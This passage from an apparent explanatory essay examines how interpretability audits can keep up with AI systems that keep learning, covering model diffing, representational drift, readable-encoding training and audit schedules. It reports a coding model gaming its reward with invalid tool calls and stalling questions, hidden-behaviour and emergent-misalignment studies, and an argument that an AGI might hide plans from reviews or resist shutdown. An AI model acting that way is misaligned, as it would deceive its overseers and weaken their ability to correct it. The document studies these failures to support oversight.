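To catch these mistakes, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could account for the old model's activations. They calculated the scale that best fits the feature to the old model (*β*₁) and to the new model (*β*₂), then took the ratio *β*₁/*β*₂. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

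They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise length. Most of the features it marked as exclusive passed the test, including those for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings.

Even with this version, replacing the base model's form of every feature with the chat model's closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. Much of the rest was in the reconstruction error, which has no labelled features. An analyst who finds nothing alarming among a crosscoder's exclusive features therefore hasn't ruled out an important change.

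Apparent splits can also come from the analyst's tools. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), one method was applied to the same network with two dictionary sizes. The small dictionary produced a single "Golden Retriever" feature, and one four times as large produced six related features, for things such as fur, tails and puppies. So an analyst who studied the shop's agent with a small dictionary in January and a large one in June might report that "customer" had split even though the agent had not changed.

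Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, extends the warning to concepts whose directions have rotated, and advises treating any supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. This limitation is serious for a system whose code drifts while it learns, because content that has only moved could be reported as new.

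Other methods try to narrow down where a feature came from. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder from the old model and fine-tunes it in stages. Barez and colleagues explain that the stages separate the effects of new data and new weights, and that a feature that appears only with both probably came from the model's own fine-tuning.

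*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that may be better suited to new links. The method learns a correction that makes the old model's layers compute what the new model's layers compute, so each feature in the correction represents a change in computation. In the shop's agent, such a feature might show "customer" leading to "ask for the order number again".

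### Small changes with large effects

Standard crosscoders also miss some real changes. If an update affects only a few rare situations, leaving out the features involved barely raises the average reconstruction error, so the crosscoder may not learn them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) therefore adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, *h*₂ − *h*₁, using only features outside a reserved shared set.

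They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow quirk, such as believing a false fact about baking or hiding a secret word. For each, they steered with the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model, adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model ran. They found features connected to the quirk in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared features and four for one version of BatchTopK.

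A tool built to find small differences might also report false ones, so Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a model. Every feature outside the shared set had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, which correctly indicates no difference. Identical copies are an easy test, though, and a harder one would compare two checkpoints whose codes had drifted while their knowledge stayed the same.

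### Concepts that form and fade during training

Crosscoders can also follow a model through its training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the small language model Pythia-160M, from its random starting weights to step 143,000, and did the same for a larger version.

Many of the features began to form around step 1,000. At about that point, feature directions shifted until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then they rotated slowly. Most features that formed lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, but 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 10,000 steps, so this is weaker evidence about the long remainder of training. New concepts formed and directions rotated in the same run, and an analyst with only two checkpoints would have had to separate the two changes.

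In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied when features start to matter for choosing the right verb form, as in "the dogs are", by estimating how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the token "man" had a clear effect after one billion tokens of training, almost none after four billion, and a clear effect again after 286 billion. Someone who audited only the four-billion-token checkpoint would have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to the task.

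Concepts tied to particular words or languages also showed signs of merging, gradually giving way to more general ones. In another model, OLMo-1B, accuracy on these tasks mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, but the activations kept changing up to three trillion.

Parts of a network can also acquire new functions. Barez and colleagues describe attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that first help continue repeated sequences and later help the model infer a task from examples.

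These models were learning language from scratch, so they probably gained concepts much faster than a mature agent would. The results show what kinds of change to expect from continual learning, but not how often each would happen.

### Emergent misalignment

A small update can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of its training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

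Researchers at OpenAI later compared feature activity before and after such fine-tuning and found that some features for "personas", including a toxic one, had become more active. Kassem and colleagues found a feature with a similar role in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It responded most strongly to texts such as manipulative role-play and cryptocurrency speculation. Strengthening it made the models' answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less harmful.

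Strengthening the same feature also produced harmful answers in the original models, before any harmful fine-tuning, so the capacity was already there but normally inactive. This looks more like an existing concept gaining influence over the model's behavior than like a new concept. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also reports that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned version it examined.

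Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to realign the models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment also depend on the choice of judge and threshold, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely.

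Bad content may not be the whole cause either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too, possibly because any further training can partly overwrite earlier safety training.

### Would an earlier audit have warned of it?

A behavioural audit before the fine-tuning would have found that the model answered "I am bored" harmlessly. A thorough audit of its features might have found the one for manipulative role-play, and the label would have been correct. But a model trained on a large part of the internet represents many unpleasant things, so finding this feature would have given the auditor little reason to expect it to shape answers about boredom a few weeks later.

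The original activations contained some relevant information. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards, and explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. However, they fitted these predictions using scores from models that were already misaligned, and an auditor wouldn't have those scores in advance. To provide a warning, the method would have to work for an update that wasn't used to fit it.

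The fine-tuning made an existing feature more active, so an auditor who had already found that feature and was monitoring it with a probe might have detected the change soon after it happened. But the probe would have had to stay accurate after the update, and many of the probes that Duan tested lost accuracy after fine-tuning.

Checking the training data against known features is more promising as an advance warning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which data that caused misalignment tended to involve features close to harmful ones. Removing the half of a mixed training set that was closest to toxic features cut Gemma-2 2B's misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. This was better than removing examples at random and about as good as filtering with a language model. An auditor could label harmful features before an update and check the new data against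 them, but would need access to that data. If a system learns from its daily work, its experiences would have to be screened as they arrive, and some harmful ones would probably still get through, since filtering in the experiment left 57 misaligned outputs.

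## Keeping representations stable while learning continues

A developer could try to stop the representations from changing instead of repairing probes after every change. Researchers have developed several methods to prevent forgetting when a network learns something new, and some of these also keep its representations nearly fixed. In the experiments so far, this has made the network worse at learning new things.

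### Why networks forget

Gradient descent improves a network only on the examples in its current training data, so learning a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. In the old task the inputs are (1, 0) and the answer should be 1, so the weights (1, 0) are correct. In a new task the inputs are (1, 1) and the answer should be 3. Because the two inputs are equal, training raises both weights by the same amount and stops at (2, 1). The network now gets the new task right, but it answers 2 instead of 1 on the old task.

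The weights (1, 2) would have worked for both tasks, but nothing in the new example favours them over (2, 1). The training program needs some information about the old task, and there are three common ways to provide it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. For one old task, the training program minimises

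*L*ₙₑw + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ₖ(*θ*ₖ − *v*ₖ)²

where *L*ₙₑw is the loss on the new task, *θ*ₖ is the current value of weight *k*, *v*ₖ is its value at the end of the old task, *F*ₖ is its estimated importance and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, only *w*₁ affects the old answer, so *F*₁ is 1 and *F*₂ is 0. Changing *w*₂ costs nothing, and training ends at (1, 2).

Learning without forgetting (LwF) protects a network's existing outputs and needs no old examples. Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs and must now learn birds. LwF first saves a copy of the network and runs the bird pictures through it. If the copy rates a sparrow as 70% cat and 30% dog, LwF trains the network to keep giving about the same ratings for those two categories while it learns birds.

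Replay stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones during training. When trained on both examples, the two-weight network also ends up at (1, 2).

### Which methods allow drift

Replay allows weight changes that preserve a network's behaviour, but EWC can penalise them. In the network with one hidden unit described earlier, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both copy the input to the output, but the second pair doubles the hidden activity. Replay allows changing the first pair to the second because the network still gives the right answer for every stored example. If both weights have an importance of 1, EWC adds a penalty of *λ*/2 × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625*λ* for the same change.

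Van der Veldt and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to sort continual-learning methods. Methods that freeze parts of a network or penalise changes to its weights should counteract drift. Replay should allow drift, because later layers can adjust as the representations in earlier layers change. Methods that constrain only the outputs should also allow it.

Another family of methods restricts new learning to directions that don't interfere with old tasks. The network's responses to old tasks can still change under these methods, and van der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment in which they did while performance stayed stable. A probe trained on the earlier responses may therefore stop working even if the network's behaviour is preserved.

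### Drift under four training methods

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin compared the methods directly. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier from scratch on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five new categories. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and recorded its activations. They trained ten networks for each condition. They also replaced a standard component that stores running averages of past data, because changes in those averages could have looked like drift.

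| Method | What it protects | Earlier tasks | New tasks | Change in the first task's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | Forgotten quickly | Learned | Large, but with forgetting |
| EWC | Important weights | Kept | Learned poorly | Almost none |
| LwF | Outputs | Partly kept | Learned | Moderate drift |
| Replay | Answers to stored examples | Kept best | Learned | Drift that grew with each task |

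Replay gave the best overall performance, and the representation of the first task drifted throughout. Accuracy on that task stayed high, so this was drift in the strict sense. Later layers changed faster than earlier ones, as measured by how far each picture's activations moved.

The relations between pictures were more stable than the activations. Si and Qin measured how similar the activations were for each pair of pictures, then scored how closely these similarities matched between checkpoints. The score is 1 when the similarities are identical, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. In the three later stages of the network, it was 0.87–0.97 from one task to the next and still about 0.68–0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift, but not all of it, was therefore close to a rotation, which an analyst could correct by realigning the activations.

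The earliest stage didn't fit this pattern. Its score was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints and varied a lot between networks. An analyst therefore can't assume that a probe on the first layers will keep working as the network learns.

Si and Qin also trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity develops over time, on 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. In each trial, the network received a stimulus, sometimes had to wait, and then responded. Without protection, it could no longer do most of the earlier tasks after learning new ones. With replay, its accuracy on each task learned so far was nearly always at least 0.95. The few exceptions were temporary. For example, accuracy dropped on tasks that required a response towards a stimulus just after the network had learned the opposite rule.

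Meanwhile, the correlation between the network's activity on the first task at different checkpoints fell steadily, to 0.59 for the checkpoints furthest apart. The most stable part of the code was each unit's average activity over a trial, with a correlation of about 0.63, and the least stable was the timing of its activity within the trial, at about 0.43. A label such as "this unit is active on this task" would therefore probably have stayed accurate longer than "this unit becomes active just before the response".

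### The cost of a fixed code

The poor learning under EWC could have come from the way it restricts weights and not from the stable code itself. To test this, Si and Qin returned to the image networks trained with replay and added a penalty that acted on the code directly. They saved the activations *r*₁(*x*) for a set of pictures *x* after the first task, and from then on minimised

*L*ᵣₑₚₗₐᵧ + *λ*ₐ · average of ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)‖² / *s*

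where *r*(*x*) is the current activation, *s* is the average squared size of the original activations and *λ*ₐ is the strength of the anchor. The weights could move freely as long as these activations stayed where they were.

Stronger anchoring reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task about the same, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. This is the best evidence so far that keeping a code stable makes new tasks harder to learn, because only the strength of the anchor varied.

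A different kind of anchor might interfere less with learning new tasks. This one penalised every movement of the activations, including rotations that an analyst could easily undo. Holding fixed only the directions that a few important probes read, or only the similarities between pictures, might be enough. Si and Qin acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out a less disruptive scheme. A much larger network might also have more room to learn new tasks around a fixed part of the code, but their experiments didn't vary the network's size.

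The comparison of the four methods has other weaknesses. Si and Qin didn't match the methods for retention of old tasks, learning of new ones or weight change, so the results don't rank them. They used a very strong EWC penalty, and a weaker one would presumably have allowed more learning and more drift. EWC and LwF didn't work reliably enough in the recurrent networks to compare, so it is unclear whether the differences between methods found in image networks hold more generally. Si and Qin also tested the image networks with each picture's task already specified, and always presented the tasks in the same order.

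Researchers also disagree about whether drift is useful. Van der Veldt and colleagues see it as a by-product of a system that learns new things while keeping old ones, and find no obvious way that it helps prevent forgetting. Some neuroscientists have suggested that drift helps the brain take in new information. The anchoring result fits both views, since the penalty might have blocked useful drift or might only have blocked weight changes that the new tasks required.

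Why drift occurs matters for interpretability. If it is only a by-product of learning, someone may find an algorithm that learns as well with less drift. But if a network needs drift to keep learning, developers will always have to give up some learning for stable representations. Si and Qin propose settling this with experiments that vary drift while holding retention, new learning and weight change constant.

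### Training a model to stay readable

An analyst doesn't need the whole representation to stay fixed if the important information remains easy to find. Dingeto developed a training method for this purpose called RECAP ("Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors"). RECAP was the extra objective in the experiment described earlier, where words became unreadable once ordinary training continued without it.

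RECAP attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one of the model's layers during training. Each head tries to predict a fact that the developer has chosen, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text. The training program minimises

*L*ₗₐₙ + *w* · *L*ₕₑₐ

where *L*ₗₐₙ is the usual loss for predicting text, *L*ₕₑₐ is the heads' error and *w* sets how much the heads count. This changes the model as well as the heads, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. The code can still move, because the heads keep training and move with it.

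Dingeto tested the result with new probes rather than the heads, because a head and a model could adapt to each other so that only that head could read the model's representations. In a language model with 160 million weights, new probes for 64 chosen words reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 in a model trained without RECAP.

The new probes also showed that the 512 chosen words hadn't become readable at all. Most of the words were absent from any given passage, so the heads got a low error by always predicting "absent". Giving the "present" cases more weight fixed this.

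For 64 words, RECAP raised the text-prediction loss by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This increase was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, or about 13–18% less probability. Dingeto also gave the heads ten times as much weight in the runs with 512 words, so the number of words may not explain the whole difference.

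The developer has to keep applying the heads for as long as the model learns, but applying them on every tenth training step preserved most of the benefit. After 2,000 steps of further training, a new probe could still identify which of the 64 words was present 89% of the time, compared with 17% without the heads.

RECAP can help catch false explanations of what a model represents. Dingeto trained a second network to describe the model's activations in words, then replaced true words with false ones, choosing the false words that scored highest on the usual automatic metric. A probe on the RECAP model separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the comparison model was at chance.

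RECAP protects only the content the developer names in advance. When Dingeto repeated the test with words outside the chosen 64, RECAP gave no advantage. So it wouldn't help with a concept the system forms later, such as the shop agent's concept of an AI shopping assistant, until someone discovered it and added a head for it.

Training a head also requires many examples with known answers, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for a system's intentions.

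Even when the content is readable, the model may not be using it. Changing the activations at the layer Dingeto monitored barely affected the model's behaviour. That layer could hold accurate information for the heads to read while the model's behaviour depends on information stored elsewhere. Dingeto also measured RECAP's effect on performance only in text prediction, so it remains unknown whether RECAP makes a model worse at learning new tasks, as anchoring did.

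### Learning outside a fixed core

A developer can avoid this trade-off by freezing the main network and storing new information somewhere else. The simplest store is text, where an agent writes notes about its work and a retrieval program later adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Because the weights don't change, the main risk to a probe is that new notes are unlike anything the analyst tested it on.

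Saving the note "customers give up if asked for their order number again" could change the shop agent's behaviour as much as learning this in its weights, but a reviewer could delete the note.

Notes don't store some skills well, though. Reading about the rules of thumb Byrnes's charismatic salesperson uses wouldn't make someone else equally good at selling.

Small added modules, such as LoRA corrections, are a compromise that works for small updates but not for larger skills. Transformer compares them to a sticky note in a cookbook, which leaves the original recipes untouched, and says each module takes up about as much memory as a short phone video.

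Freezing the original weights doesn't freeze the activations, though, so even Duan's separate LoRA modules damaged probes. These modules help an analyst mainly because a developer can switch one off to recover the original model exactly, then compare the two versions on the same inputs.

The brain seems to have a similar division of labour. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly learns specific episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that drift is greatest in the hippocampus and smaller in areas close to the senses and muscles, which roughly fits the theory. AI developers could similarly put fast learning in one part of a system and leave another part that learns more slowly and is easier to interpret.

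But representations in the cortex also drift, as seen in the parietal and piriform cortex of mice. Van der Veldt and colleagues also suggest that drift accumulates as signals pass from one area to the next. If so, even a fixed network would produce changing activity when its input came from a part that drifts. An analyst studying a brain-like AGI with a slow-learning cortex could probably update their interpretation less often, but would still need to update it.

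### How deployed agents learn today

The AI agents in use in late 2026 mostly learn by keeping notes. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new memory system for ChatGPT, built on a background process it calls "dreaming", which turns past conversations into a summary that users can read and correct. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company's latest model has an "Active Memory" that carries important context about a user across conversations and retrieves what is relevant to the current task.

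Anthropic's agents store memories as ordinary files. The company's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes controls over which agents can read or change them, and logs for auditing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company added its own form of "dreaming", in which agents review recent work to find recurring mistakes and useful memories.

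Inventive HQ explains that this process merges duplicate notes, resolves contradictions and removes outdated entries, but doesn't retrain the model. Anthropic compares it to the way the hippocampus consolidates memories during sleep. The comparison is partial, because consolidation in the brain is thought to change the cortex too, while an agent's weights don't change.

No public evidence shows that a leading general-purpose model changes its weights while it serves users. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the weights of deployed models such as Claude and GPT-4 as fixed between updates. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems don't update their weights during use. These statements are almost a year old, but the later announcements about memory are consistent with them. The Oxford group also notes that companies disclose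 little about how often they update their models.

The closest known exception is Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly. For an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

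Composer 2.5, a later version of Composer, rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Each version is frozen while people use it, so an analyst could in principle save and study every one. But at the fastest rate, more than 30 new versions would come out in the week an analyst might spend on one.

This training produced modest gains. In tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned some unwanted habits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score.

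Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The imaginary shop agent does much the same when it stalls customers by asking for their order number. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem because they were monitoring the model's behaviour and saw edits becoming less frequent. They then changed the reward.

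## One-time audits or continual re-analysis of a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI would keep changing after an audit, so someone would have to examine it again. Byrnes doubts that people could do this fast enough, partly because it would take so much work and partly because firms compete.

### Byrnes's argument

He makes the argument in four short points, mostly phrased as questions, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Written as premises, they are:

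1. People may never understand some entries in the AGI's world model.
2. Even if careful study could explain any single entry, there are millions of them.
3. The AGI keeps learning as it runs, so analysts would have to keep pausing it to study its changed world model and desires.
4. A developer that keeps pausing its AGI will probably lose to a careless competitor that doesn't.

Byrnes therefore thinks people shouldn't count on interpretability to make a brain-like AGI safe, but he supports the research and would use it as one part of a plan. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than a language model, because all four problems would remain either way.

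A frozen model's entries are also numerous and hard to interpret, but analysts could spend years on them and eventually finish. With a system that keeps learning, finished work goes out of date while they do the rest. Competition would matter little if reviews were quick and cheap, so a lot depends on how much changes each day and how long each change takes to check.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives another reason why an early audit may reveal little about an AGI's later goals. Programmers can choose the environment in which the AGI first learns, its "childhood". But once the AGI works in the real world, Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever habits suit it there. Those habits would depend on its reward function and the world, and hardly at all on its childhood.

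By this reasoning, an auditor could check some parts of the system once. Programmers write the reward function and the learning algorithm, and both can stay fixed until someone edits them. But Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function would make an AGI care about people. An auditor who read every line of this code still couldn't predict what the AGI would come to want.

### Studying copies instead of pausing

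A developer can save a copy of the AGI's weights and let the original keep running while analysts study the copy. This removes most of the need for pauses, but the analysts' results will be slightly out of date. If a study takes a week and 1% of the features, chosen at random, change each day, then about 7% (1 − 0.99⁷) will have changed by the time the analysts finish.

Saved copies also help analysts trace a problem to its source. Suppose the developer of the shop agent saves a copy every day and notices on day 128 that the agent is stalling customers. Testing the copy from day 64 shows whether the habit began in the first or second half, and seven tests, each halving the remaining days, are enough to find the day it began. If the developer also logs what the agent learned from, analysts can then look for the experiences responsible. This method works only for a habit that someone has noticed,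 and it is reliable only if the habit persisted once it began.

Anthropic's researchers traced a fault to its source in a similar way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers used a second model to put the activations into words. In one conversation, these descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

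A log of every weight update is of limited use because nobody has labelled what the weights represent. Running the same inputs through two versions of the model is more informative, but it can also miss changes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests ways to find hidden behaviours by comparing a fine-tuned model with a reference version. One method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviours from synthetic documents, but only about as well as the baseline on models that had learned them from example conversations.

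Copying an AGI can also add to the work of auditing it. The careless competitor in Byrnes's argument runs 100,000 AGIs. If they start with identical weights and each learns from its own job, they will soon have 100,000 different world models. The developer would have to audit them separately or find a way to combine what they learn into a single set of weights.

### How many people it would take

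Suppose a world model contains 10 million features and 1% of them change each day. These numbers are invented, because there is no brain-like AGI to measure. Analysts would need to review 100,000 features daily. At one minute each, that is about 1,670 hours of work, or some 208 people working eight hours. The general formula is

people = features × share changing per day × minutes per feature / 480

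where 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. The result depends heavily on the rate of change and on how much of the work software can do.

| Share changing per day | Features to review | People, no automation | People, 90% automated | People, 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 21 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 208 | 21 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 2,083 | 208 | 21 |

A large AI company could afford 208 analysts, but that is only enough to keep existing labels up to date, and the team would first have to label all 10 million features. If the changes were random, some early labels would become outdated while the team worked on the rest. About 63% of the features would have an accurate label after 100 days, and reaching 95% would take about 300 days. A team half the size would never have accurate labels for more than 50% of the features.

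One minute per feature is also optimistic. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) mentions a manual analysis of how a small network closes quotation marks in computer code. The analysis identified four key neurons and took about one researcher-day. At that rate, about two hours per feature, keeping up with 100,000 changes a day would take 25,000 people.

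Ten million features may also be too few, since *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that a large sparse autoencoder can extract millions from a single layer. But many features don't matter for safety. Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring" ones that track things like syntax. If analysts could safely ignore 99% of the changes, two people would be enough. But they would first have to identify those changes, and a feature that seems boring can become relevant to safety, as an "order number" feature would if the shop agent started using it to stall customers.

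Reviewing a random sample would take much less work and would show roughly what share of the labels were out of date, but it would be a poor way to find rare dangers. If ten of the 10 million features were related to deceiving supervisors, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

### What automated interpretation can do in 2026

In the usual automated method, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of what they have in common. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly other passages will activate the feature. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the description scores.

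A single attempt at labeling a feature often produces a label that is too vague or wrong. For example, one feature in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests was labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, although it mainly responded to informal French. Their system checks a label by writing 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs these through the model being studied and uses the mistakes to revise the label.

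The system ranked a revised label above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and for about 80% with stronger models. Each feature took an average of 176 seconds and cost $0.006 with GPT-4o mini. At those rates, reviewing 100,000 features a day would cost about $610 and require about 204 copies of the system running around the clock.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a frontier model would cost less than $0.13 per feature, or about $12,400 a day for 100,000 features. That may be too low, because the measured cost for GPT-4o mini was about three times the estimate from the same method. Even at $40,000 a day, the system would cost less than $200 a day for each of the 208 people it replaced. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle at this rate of change.

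Accuracy is a bigger problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Its descriptions scored 91.4% for what activates a feature but only 66.7% for the feature's effects. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, about 45 times as many as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system.

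DAFI found good descriptions of both the cause and the effect of 215 features, and the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. One feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British English words such as "whilst", though the researchers could not establish why. A reviewer who checked only what activates a feature could miss a change like the shop agent's new link from "customer" to stalling. Rechecking the feature's effects would give the reviewer a chance to catch it.

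DAFI also improves with practice, which would help with repeated reviews. It saves methods that worked on earlier features and reuses them. The share of new features for which it passed every test rose from 58% to 92% after 120 features, with most of the gain in the first 20. The saved methods also improved its results on a different language model, so an agent might not have to start again when the system it studies has changed.

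Even a 92% pass rate would leave people to check 8,000 of the 100,000 daily changes. At one minute per change, that is a day's work for about 17 people. Labels that pass can still be wrong, because a description passes if it gets 80% of its predictions about activation right and accounts for half of the measured effect. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model judge the explanations linking cause and effect, the two models agreed on 80.4% of pass decisions.

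These results come from small language models with about two billion weights. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando expect their method to do worse on features that are abstract or depend on context, and a feature for "my supervisor won't notice this" would probably be both.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone. This avoids labelling a fixed list of features, and it could help with concepts that have no short name, since a description can be as long as a paragraph. The rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals, so the text leaves out a good deal.

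The text also contains errors, such as a claim that a passage mentions a particular king when the passage refers only to his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm important findings by other means. If the system kept learning, they would also have to keep retraining the two copies, which could become outdated like any other fitted reader.

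### From labels to a verdict

An auditor needs to know whether the system has a dangerous goal, and a correct label for every feature wouldn't directly answer that. Companies already use AI agents to look for such goals. Anthropic, for example, uses them to help audit its own models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

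In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent of this kind succeeds. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. The agent could make up to ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour about 37% of the time by chatting with the model, and a little over half the time with the best tools.

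The best tools used another model to write a wide variety of prompts and didn't read the models' internals. Tools that did read internals helped mainly with models that were easier to audit. One exception was a model that subtly argued against AI regulation. The agent never detected this by chatting with certain versions of the model, but it guessed correctly when it saw that features for "AI governance and oversight" were among the most active on ordinary prompts.

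Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence, a problem that faster labelling wouldn't fix. The agents gave up on useful tools after a few tries, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and didn't recognise it as important.

Repeating an audit does less to make up for a low success rate than it would if the audits were independent. Five independent audits, each with a 50% chance of finding a hidden goal, would find it 97% of the time. But some behaviours are consistently harder to find than others, and an auditing agent that never triggers a behaviour can miss it every time. Repeated audits should therefore vary their methods.

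### When to review

Reviews at fixed intervals are the easiest to plan and enforce, but a harmful change that begins at a random moment will go unnoticed, on average, for half the interval plus the time the review takes. If 1% of features change at random each day, about 60% will have changed by the end of a 90-day interval.

A capable AGI could also prepare for a review it expected. Byrnes argues that an AI good enough at planning will treat the risk of being shut down or edited like any other obstacle, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Unannounced reviews would make preparation harder, but the AGI might still hide its plans all the time.

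Developers could instead hold a review whenever the system has changed by a certain amount. For instance, they might run the same thousand inputs through it every night and call in analysts when the activations differ too much from those of the last audited version. They should compare with that version rather than the previous night's, because small changes can add up without any single night's change exceeding the limit. Analysts could also use the results to see which probes need attention first, and Duan's predictor of stale probes could help rank them.

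This schedule concentrates effort on periods of rapid change, but the amount of change is a poor guide to its importance. A rotation that leaves the content intact could trigger a review, while a small update that makes a harmful feature more active might not. The nightly check would also miss a new concept that appears only in situations its inputs don't cover.

The fastest option is a set of readouts that run continuously and keep learning alongside the system, as the heads in Dingeto's RECAP do. Byrnes's scorecard for thoughts is similar. One version would have perhaps 30,000 small predictors, one for every word in the dictionary, to show programmers what the AGI is thinking about. The AGI's reward wouldn't depend on their outputs, so it would have less reason to learn to fool them.

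Continuous readouts could raise an alarm within seconds, but like RECAP's heads, they cover only what someone has named in advance and need correct labels to learn from. Byrnes considers training his predictors on labelled videos, and says the AGI might have to rewatch them occasionally to keep the predictors up to date with its changing world model. Without such labels, readouts that correct themselves could all shift together to a wrong meaning, as in the models of the brain's readouts.

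False alarms are another drawback of constant monitoring. If 100,000 features change each day and 0.1% of them wrongly look dangerous, analysts will have 100 false alarms a day to investigate.

A developer would probably want all three schedules, since each misses different things. The developer could use continuous readouts to watch for known dangers, the nightly comparison to decide when to recheck those readouts, and occasional full reviews to look for new concepts that need their own readouts.

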